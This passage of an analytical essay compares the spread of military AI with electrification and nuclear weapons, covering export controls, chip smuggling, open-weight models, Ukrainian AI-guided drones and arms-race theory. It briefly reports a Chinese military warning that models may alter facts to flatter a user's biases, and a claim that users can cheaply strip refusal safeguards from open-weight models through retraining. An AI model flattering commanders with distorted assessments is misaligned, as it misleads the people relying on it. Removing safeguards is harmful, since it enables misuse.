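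In the table, naval wireless took only a year longer to spread than the submarine, which Ding and Dafoe present as a technology that spread quickly. A single electrical application could therefore spread about as fast as a new weapon. The long delay comes from counting all the applications together, including radar, which arrived in the 1940s. Electricity also affected the outcome of campaigns, such as the defeat of the German submarines, well before armed forces had finished adopting it. So even if military AI takes decades to spread everywhere, it could still have a significant effect on wars before then.

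### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia, which was a great power in 1914 but far behind in electricity, to find out which militaries gain most. At Tannenberg in August 1914, the Germans destroyed a Russian army and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies in the campaign had just 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked people who could encrypt messages, so the Germans listened to their marching orders.

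The Russian military tried hard to develop electrical technology by training scientists, paying for research and subsidising domestic companies. It did well in some areas. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian Mine School. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported parts such as high-voltage transformers, which its own industry couldn't replace when the First World War cut off supplies. Russia didn't reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

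Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may have been worse at adopting anything new. To test whether either explains Russia's failure with electricity, Ding and Dafoe look at the submarine, another disruptive technology of the period, but one that had few civilian uses and needed only a narrow group of specialists. If poverty or a conservative military culture were the cause, Russia should have done just as badly with submarines.

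In fact, Russia did much better with submarines. It launched the *Krab*, the first submarine designed to lay mines, in 1912, and entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines. Its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant vessels in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank fifteen there over the whole war. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships. Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia lacked the broad industrial base that electrification required, but that submarines did not need one.

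This comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause. Submarines depended on batteries and electric motors when submerged, and Ding and Dafoe note that Russia relied on Germany for some of its submarine engines. The scale also differed, since a navy can find enough experts for 18 submarines, but an army of millions needs thousands of telephones and trained operators. Russia might have failed in the same way with any technology it needed in such quantities, general-purpose or not. The Russian defeat at Tannenberg also had other causes, including two commanders' failure to coordinate their advance.

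### Does the gap narrow or widen?

Horowitz thought in 2018 that AI might narrow the gaps between militaries if its military uses grew out of commercial ones. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued more generally that general-purpose technologies narrow gaps between countries more than prestige projects such as space programmes do. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a dynamo does not electrify an army. They find that a general-purpose technology can widen the gap when the countries with the strongest militaries also have the strongest civilian industries.

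Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe less than it seems, because both sides make conditional claims. In Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, the obstacles depend on the innovation, so an army might be good at adopting one use of AI and bad at another. Ding and Dafoe accept this and add that the military's access to a large civilian industry and its workers affects every use. They think a wide pool of AI engineers matters more than a few star researchers, because somebody has to adapt general models to hundreds of particular jobs.

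The case of electricity disproves the idea that general-purpose technologies always even out military power between countries, but it can't show that they usually make it more unequal. Ding and Dafoe studied one technology and compared two countries in detail, and they describe the result as a building block. They also warn that AI systems, unlike electrical equipment, can act autonomously, and that military competition today may differ from that of the late nineteenth century.

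A country could evidently do very well with one electrical application without having a leading electrical industry. Germany's industry, led by Siemens and AEG, was larger than Britain's in 1914, yet Britain won the contest in radio intelligence at sea. Japan's industry was small in 1905, but a Japanese scout ship used wireless to report the Russian fleet's approach before the battle of Tsushima, where Japan destroyed that fleet.

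The theory gives no clear answer for the United States and China, because both have strong AI industries. A lot depends on how well each military can use what its companies make. Ding and Dafoe were more confident in their assessment of Russia, whose civilian AI sector was tiny.

A country with a weak industry can also borrow from a stronger one more easily now than in 1914. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Russia had no comparable way to replace German transformers once the First World War began. Such borrowing helps weaker countries catch up, although a copied model doesn't come with the engineers to adapt it.

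### Faster invention

Ding and Dafoe dated the current wave of AI to breakthroughs in the early 2010s. They wrote that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That date depends on counting from a recent breakthrough rather than from the 1950s, when AI research began. If they had counted from the dynamo of 1866 for electricity, the delay in American factories would have been over fifty years. They also mentioned evidence that productivity gains have come sooner with each new general-purpose technology.

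AI itself is improving much faster than electrical machinery did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and they now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

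The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

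Most of the tasks are in software and have answers that a computer can check, unlike a general's plan for an operation. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which takes judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But within a year, the newest models had moved from clearly below METR's standard to borderline above it.

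Performance also drops when models do real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of models' time horizons, the length of tasks they complete 80% of the time, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These companies have some of the world's best AI engineers and few of an army's restrictions on data, so armed forces should expect a gap at least as large.

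None of these measurements shows how fast soldiers will adopt AI. Ding and Dafoe warned against confusing rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption. An army can put an excellent model on its network and find that hardly anyone uses it.

### The Pentagon

In the American military, however, many people do use AI. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. It passed a million users in about two months, and all but one of the military services made it their main AI platform (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*). By September 2026, it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), whereas no electrical technology reached half of a military's staff in nine months.

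GenAI.mil spread quickly because Pentagon staff already had computers and networks, and many had used chatbots at home. A factory owner in 1890, by contrast, had to buy the generator, wiring and motors, and then rearrange the building. The delay that Ding and Dafoe describe comes from waiting for complementary changes, so it should be short where an earlier technology has already brought them about.

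But most of this use is shallow. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gives the examples of writing a job description and preparing a report to Congress, which used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. He said he was talking about "the average employee", not soldiers in a combat command. Only 50,000 people had signed up for training when 1.5 million were using GenAI.mil, though there was a waiting list. Factories also used electricity for lighting, which was useful but changed little about the work, before they rebuilt production around motors.

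AI has gone further in intelligence and planning. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude in the war on Iran. Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System software. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as an experiment in labelling drone video, and it took nine years to reach a central role in a war, slightly faster than naval wireless. In June 2026, Michael said at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that people still drew up the target lists independently of AI. He said AI could help them decide when to strike, based on factors such as weather and the position of friendly forces.

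*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment by former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler, identifies eight bottlenecks and uses autonomous drones as its example. According to GovAI's summary, AI already plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but spreading it more widely could be more difficult, especially in physical autonomous systems. Those systems need hardware, which a software update can't supply.

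The way the Pentagon is organised also holds it back. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, reports that many units aren't set up to do so. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported a survey of defence IT leaders in which 97% credited generative AI with measurable productivity gains, but fewer than a quarter had extended AI across their workflows. Of those surveyed, 88% said their organisation was more likely to start a new pilot project than to expand an old one. They blamed poor cybersecurity planning, compliance rules and lack of money. A force can run pilot projects for years without changing how it works, much as Russia had excellent electric mines but hardly any telephones.

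The Pentagon has also repeatedly reorganised its AI leadership. It set up a joint AI centre in 2018, replaced it in 2022 with a chief digital and AI office, and in August 2025 put that office under its research and engineering branch. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argued that this last move would add bureaucracy and suggest to soldiers that AI was still an experiment. The warning was wrong about office work, since GenAI.mil appeared four months later and spread very fast. It may still be right about combat systems, which must go through slower budgeting and testing.

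The Pentagon is short of staff to test AI. Its "responsible AI" rules are meant to speed up adoption by giving soldiers reason to trust their systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. But the office that oversees the rules had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Skills are also scarce elsewhere, and RAND has proposed certificates that airmen could build up over their careers (Stassis, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, 2026). The Army may have had a similar problem in 1910, though certificates would not have closed its pay gap.

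Ding and Dafoe's point about depending on civilian industry has proved especially relevant. A strong civilian industry helps a military only if the two can agree on terms, and the Pentagon and Anthropic could not. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance. The Pentagon refused, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which a judge ruled unlawful in August. The Army had given way when its electrical standards differed from industry's, but this time the government tried to make the supplier give way, and cut itself off from one of the strongest AI companies in its own country.

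Military AI also faces a secrecy problem that coastal forts didn't have. Michael said that secret work has to run on specialised clouds isolated from other networks, so the Pentagon can't just rent commercial capacity for it. The Army abandoned its separate power systems because they cost too much, but it can't abandon separate systems for classified computing.

### The Chinese military

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is also buying commercial AI. Two committees of the US House of Representatives examined its procurement records, and *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises their findings. The PLA sought servers that could run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. It wanted AI for cyberattack training, medical records, and writing software on isolated networks. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit made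 several visits to the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer.

The committees' chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, so they had a reason to emphasise alarming findings. Still, the records are evidence against the older view, which Ding and Dafoe cite from a 2013 book, that China's military had only weak links to its civilian information technology sector. The records can't establish routine use, because a purchase request shows only what a unit wants. Americans know far more about how many of their own staff log in to GenAI.mil than about how Chinese officers use DeepSeek.

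Chinese military writers have doubts about relying on AI. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the PLA's official newspaper warned that models may alter facts to suit a user's biases, and called this a "severe threat". A commander who already wants to attack could get a flattering assessment of the plan from a model. This is a sensible reason to adopt AI slowly, and it applies equally to American officers.

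Concern about authority may be another obstacle, as it was when American captains resisted radio. The same newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that this promise can hold under Xi Jinping.

The PLA also has less experience to learn from. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) questions whether it is ready for battle. The United States tried out its AI tools in a large air campaign in 2026, whereas China has had to rely on exercises and watching other countries' wars.

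## How military AI spreads, compared with the bomb

The Chinese military can order an AI model from a domestic company much as it orders servers, but nobody has ever been able to buy an atomic bomb that way. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, only nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Military AI will stay in as few hands only if, like the bomb, it depends on an input that others can be kept from getting.

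### Why only nine states have the bomb

Lack of knowledge did not hold the other countries back for long. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb from published sources. Within about three years they had a design that would probably have worked.

The difficult part of building a nuclear bomb is obtaining the material. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, and weapon builders generally enrich it to about 90%. Otherwise they need plutonium, which they must extract from highly radioactive reactor fuel. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its budget on making these two materials and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

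Nuclear weapons production is also hard to hide. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that it is relatively easy to notice large numbers of reactors, centrifuges and scientists, or large amounts of fuel, crossing borders, and that intelligence agencies have only a few nuclear states to watch. Exporters also restrict missile technology, so a country that has made a bomb may still struggle to deliver it.

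Suppliers can also refuse to sell. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, and the main exporting countries responded by forming a group to agree on what to withhold. Soon afterwards, the United States pressured South Korea into dropping its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium.

These barriers did not fully stop the technology from spreading: the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Scarcity also only partly explains why so few countries have the bomb. Germany and Japan could have built one but chose not to, because an ally protected them and they had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hardly any army has decided to do without AI, so even if AI required an ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium, that scarcity would probably limit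 its spread less than it limited the bomb's.

### Chips as the new uranium

Companies train leading AI models on tens of thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare these chips to uranium in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that securing uranium let states enforce rules and limit the spread of the bomb, and that computing power now has similar strategic importance. They also expect chips to matter after training, because a country's power would depend on how many it has for running AI. They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, a more modest goal than keeping them from China.

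The supply chain makes this look feasible. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But in AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn argue that chips are not like uranium, partly because nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in a few places.

But uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, and many countries mine it, though few can enrich it. Likewise, few companies can make advanced chips, although the silicon in them comes from sand. In this respect chips resemble bomb material more closely than Horowitz and Kahn allow.

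Chips stop resembling uranium once a buyer has them. Each bomb needs its own uranium, but a company that has trained a model can copy it as often as it likes, and each copy runs on far fewer chips than the training took. Withholding chips can therefore limit who trains the best models, but not who gets a copy.

Chips also go out of date, whereas uranium enriched in 1950 would still work in a bomb. This helps whoever controls the supply, because a country that gets one large shipment of chips will need another in a few years.

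ASML's machines are even harder to replace than the chips. The most advanced ones make extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and no other company sells anything like them. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to export one to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC instead uses older ASML machines, which make less advanced chips at higher cost.

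China is working on its own version. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for that by 2028, but people close to the project, some of whom called it China's Manhattan Project, thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the Netherlands will have withheld these machines from China for a little over a decade. Most other countries have no prospect of building one.

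### American export controls since 2022

The first American rule on advanced chips for China took effect on 7 October 2022, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) notes. The US government has changed its policy many times since.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States stops sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines for making them |
| October 2023 | It extends the ban to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits |
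| January to May 2025 | President Biden caps the number of chips that most other countries may buy; President Trump withdraws the rule before it takes effect |
| April to July 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, a still weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, then lets sales resume |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip |
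| June 2026 | The Commerce Department demands an export licence for two of Anthropic's models |

By the start of December 2026, the Commerce Department had also said that advanced chips going to five more countries would need licences, with an exception for American-based companies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

Nuclear suppliers have argued over individual sales, but none has changed its mind about selling bomb material to its main rival as often as the United States has about selling chips to China. The United States earns a lot of money from chips, and officials disagree about whether China should depend on American chips or get none. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. The members must also want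 to withhold it, and since 2025 the US government has been unsure whether it wants to withhold chips.

The US government has also been careless with its export licences. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved sales of H200 chips to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund already on the department's blacklist.

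### Smuggled chips

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and pointed out that one of the company's latest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports both statements.

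Prosecutors already had plenty of evidence that Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips moved through shell companies and under false paperwork. EconoTimes counts five cases and mentions relabelled goods, stops in Southeast Asia and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Some of the chips reached buyers that Washington particularly wanted to exclude. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026), published in November 2026, reports purchases by universities under American sanctions.

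Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand the year before, with 140,000 as its middle figure. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) still describes the scale as unknown after Huang's testimony.

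A two-tonne AI computer is easier to smuggle than the 25 kilograms or so of enriched uranium that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb, even though the uranium would fit in a suitcase. Ordinary companies don't buy bomb-grade uranium, and its few owners keep it under guard. Nvidia sells millions of chips to thousands of customers, who may resell them, and it has had little reason to ask where they go. American officials have found gaps in the company's checks on its buyers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that fifteen security and AI policy specialists have asked the Justice Department to find out whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were smugglers.

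### What the controls achieved

Even so, China is short of chips. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, American companies have roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies have about 10%. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which a count of owned chips would miss, but renting is unlikely to close a sevenfold gap. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits the American controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead so far, while Chinese rivals find ways around the controls.

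Horowitz and Kahn warned that controls would encourage China to make substitutes, and it has. According to Mills, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese chipmakers had 41%. But market share alone doesn't show that the substitutes are good enough, since a Chinese chipmaker can gain share at home simply because its main competitor isn't allowed to sell there. China's 10% share of world computing suggests that domestic production has not yet made up for the chips that the controls keep out.

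The controls have therefore slowed China's AI development. They still leave the Chinese military with more than enough chips, since even a tenth of the world's AI computing power is a lot for one government. They constrain Chinese companies more, by limiting how many leading models they can train and how many customers they can serve at once. A small state without a chip industry is in a much weaker position, and the exporting countries could probably keep it from training a leading model for as long as they agreed to do so.

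### Data, people and algorithms

General models learn mostly from text and images on the internet, which no government can keep from another. But only a few countries have military data such as satellite records of missile launches or recordings of each other's submarines, and they can keep it secret indefinitely. War also produces data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. Ukraine can let its allies train software on this footage and refuse everyone else.

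Skilled people are much harder to withhold. The 2022 rules bar Americans from helping China to make advanced chips, but no similar rule covers people who build AI models. Many of those people are Chinese. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 47% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. A poor country may still lose its best engineers, but because of higher salaries elsewhere rather than an export ban.

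Algorithms spread fastest. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and researchers everywhere have used it since. Companies now keep more of their methods secret, but employees change jobs and rivals work out the main ideas from the finished product, so a secret may last only months. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists other ways to catch up, including espionage, training on older hardware, and distillation. Distillation means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, as Chinese military researchers have done with American models.

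Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 64,000 chips to train could be matched four years later with 1,000. No improvement in bomb design has reduced the need for uranium nearly as much.

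DeepSeek's R1 became the best-known example in January 2025. The Chinese company had reportedly trained it for under $6 million, and Nvidia's market value fell by about $589 billion on the news, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank. The $6 million excluded earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, so it made catching up look cheaper than it was. More efficient training methods also help whoever is ahead, since a company with more chips can use them to train an even better model. A country with few chips may therefore remain behind even as matching the previous year's models gets cheaper.

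### Releasing a model

Training produces *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. A company can keep them on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. This gives the company more control than any uranium exporter has, because it can cut off a customer at any time. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer worldwide.

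A company can also publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download this *open-weight* model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer can't take it back. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that users can remove these safeguards easily and cheaply with further training.

Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the release of an AI model, as the two critics whom Gibbons draws on argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. The closest nuclear precedent was probably Atoms for Peace, an American programme begun in the 1950s that gave dozens of countries research reactors and the knowledge to run them. But the supplier could stop delivering the fuel those reactors needed, whereas a published model needs only computers and electricity.

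Open-weight models are the best argument against expecting AI to spread like the bomb, but the argument applies only if developers decide to publish them. The best open-weight models now come from China, and AsiaOne reports that officials there have talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of AI agents that serve national defence and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, and it doesn't cover the use of Chinese models over the internet. China is trying to keep military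 AI at home while its companies still win foreign customers, much as nuclear exporters sold power stations and withheld enrichment plants. The nuclear exporters could do this because a power station can't make its own fuel, but a general model can help with military planning as soon as an army installs it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its estimate from a year earlier was about 12 months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to govern open-weight models, also describes them as rapidly closing the gap.

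In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Govrin, in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, calls the largest open-weight model yet. It immediately topped a leaderboard for web programming, just ahead of Fable 5, and did better than two other leading American models on several tests at roughly 40% lower cost. The American government had restricted access to Anthropic's Fable for being too dangerous. Francis (2026), writing in *Palladium*, points out that K3 came out only a week after Anthropic could offer Fable to the public again. Anyone could then download a model that performed about as well on benchmarks.

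These comparisons probably make the gap look smaller than it is. They rely on public tests, which developers can prepare for, and on Fable rather than Mythos. Mythos was the one whose potential for cyberattacks worried Beijing, and in October 2026 AsiaOne described Chinese companies as still trying to develop their own versions. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. In late 2026, open-weight models are probably a few months behind the best public models on routine work such as coding, and further behind on the most dangerous capabilities.

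For much military work, a lag of a few months hardly matters. An army can translate intercepted messages, plan deliveries of spare parts or summarise reports with a slightly older model, and training its staff will take longer than getting a better one. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that if open models are good enough for intelligence, logistics and autonomous systems, states will have far less reason to stockpile restricted chips. Open models even have one military advantage over the best closed models, because an army can run them on an isolated network and no foreign supplier can switch them off.

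Cyberattacks are an exception. If the defender has used a newer model to find and repair flaws, an attacker with an older model may find only flaws the defender has already fixed. A lead of a few months could therefore decide whether an attack succeeds.

Governments outside the two leading countries, the United States and China, already rely on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 other jurisdictions. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they work, 19 build on an open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. Many countries can evidently train some kind of model, but few can train one as good as K3, which governments can now get for free.

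NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, an American government report on open models, warned early on that rival countries could build such models into their armed forces, and that research based on them could undercut the purpose of the chip controls.

A free model still needs hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they still fill about 1.4 terabytes, the entire memory of ten H200 chips. Any army can afford ten chips, but serving hundreds of thousands of soldiers at once would take thousands, at which point export controls matter again. An analysis in Lawfare goes further and calls open weights useless without the connected systems around them. It compares them to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China used to win long-term customers in poorer countries. "Useless" is too strong for a model that a competent engineer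 can get running in a day, but an army would need much more than the model to use it in a headquarters.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The AI that has spread furthest on the battlefield guides small attack drones and has little to do with large language models. Both sides in Ukraine use drones that cost around $500 each and send video to a pilot wearing goggles. Jamming often cuts the connection in the last few hundred metres, but AI guidance can take over for that stretch. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and a small onboard computer steers the drone into it without any signal from the pilot.

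Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units could then destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Her figures come from wartime use rather than a controlled trial, and people who make or use a weapon tend to report its better results, but even half the improvement would be worth having.

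In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits, roughly $1,500 each. If a $500 drone hits its target 15% of the time without a kit and 75% with one, each hit costs about $3,300 without the kit and $2,700 with it. The kit saves little money per hit, but a unit using it also needs far fewer flights and exposes its pilots less often. Simpler Ukrainian-made guidance modules cost much less than Auterion's, so they could save more.

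AI-guided drones don't require a scarce ingredient. Bondar describes Ukrainian developers training small models on small datasets so they can run on cheap chips. Russia does much the same. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Russian attack drone called the V2U and found that it ran on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots. Hobbyists can buy the cheapest version for about $250. American sanctions forbid sending these computers to Russia, but so many are on sale around the world that the ban is unlikely to work. A country can field guided drones without a broad industry at home, as Russia did with submarines in 1914, especially if it can import the parts.

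A military can have a technology without using it widely. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or about one in 200 of the roughly two million drones it made that year. To counter jamming, some units prefer drones connected to their pilots by a long fibre-optic cable instead of drones with AI. The cable limits where the drone can fly, but the enemy can't jam it. Under Horowitz's theory, we would expect such uneven adoption even when the technology is cheap and the need is urgent.

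### What each comparison predicts

The nuclear comparison predicts fairly well who can *train* the most advanced models. Only companies in the United States and China train them, those companies depend on a few suppliers, and governments can slow a rival by withholding chips and the machines that make them. But the delay is shorter than it was for the bomb. Pakistan took more than two decades to go from its first efforts to its first nuclear test, whereas Chinese developers working under chip controls have stayed within months of the leading American models on many tasks.

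Battlefield AI spreads more like electricity than like nuclear weapons. Cheap components and commercial software allow most armies, and probably some armed groups, to obtain guided drones, as the signatories of the 2015 open letter expected. Differences in skill and organisation will then matter more than access.

Once its developer publishes it, an advanced model can spread faster than either electricity or nuclear weapons did. Electricity reached new countries only as fast as they could build power stations, and each new nuclear state had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium. K3 took enormous resources to train, but every government with a few servers could have it on the day it was published. As long as developers keep publishing models this good, withholding chips can delay a rival's next model but will do little to keep poorer armies from using models already published.

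## What a lead is worth, and whether states are racing

Any government can now download a model nearly as good as the best public ones at routine work, so a lead of a few months may not be worth much. Racing makes sense only if being first brings a large advantage. American officials talk as though it does, and as though China were racing them for it. But two rivals can both buy more of something without being in an arms race, which requires that each buys more because the other does.

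### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, wrote the standard mathematical model of this process between the world wars. He supposed that three things determine how fast a country builds up its arms. For two identical countries with arms x and y:

yearly change in x = ky − ax + g

yearly change in y = kx − ay + g

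The number k measures how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The number a measures how much the burden of a country's own arms, such as higher taxes, slows its buildup. The last term, g, is a fixed grievance, the hostility or ambition that would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms.

If the two countries start with equal arms, they stay equal, and each one's arms change by g − (a − k)x a year. When a is larger than k, the build-up levels off at g/(a − k). Suppose that k is 0.2, a is 0.4 and g is $10 billion, and that each country spends $40 billion on arms. The rival's arms raise a country's spending by $8 billion, grievance adds $10 billion and the burden takes off $16 billion, so spending rises by $2 billion. It keeps rising, but more slowly each year, towards $50 billion, where the burden cancels the other two effects.

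Suppose the two numbers are swapped, so that k is 0.4 and a is 0.2. Each country again starts at $40 billion, and its spending rises by $18 billion in the first year, almost $22 billion in the second and $26 billion in the third. After ten years each country spends more than $500 billion. The equations put no limit on this growth, but in practice a country runs out of money, gives up or goes to war.

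Richardson tried the model on the European alliances' combined arms spending from 1909 to 1913. He found that the yearly rise grew along with the total, as in the runaway case. But he had only four yearly rises, and many other equations would fit them as well.

The model is more useful for showing what would count as evidence of a race. A large g produces high but stable spending, so two hostile countries can spend heavily and react to each other for decades without their spending growing out of control. High spending on military AI is therefore poor evidence of a race. Better evidence would be American and Chinese programmes each growing when the other's do. A country can also react only to what it believes its rival has, and that belief can be wrong, as it was about the "missile gap" of the 1950s.

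### Scharre's case against the label

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks competition in military AI should not be called an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he borrowed a test from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. According to Wallace, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 or 25%. At least two rivals of roughly equal strength must be increasing their spending this fast at the same time, and in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons.

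Military AI was nowhere near that. Bloomberg Government, which analyses federal spending, found $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget of over $700 billion, or about 0.7%. Companies spent far more on AI, but most of that money did not go to weapons.

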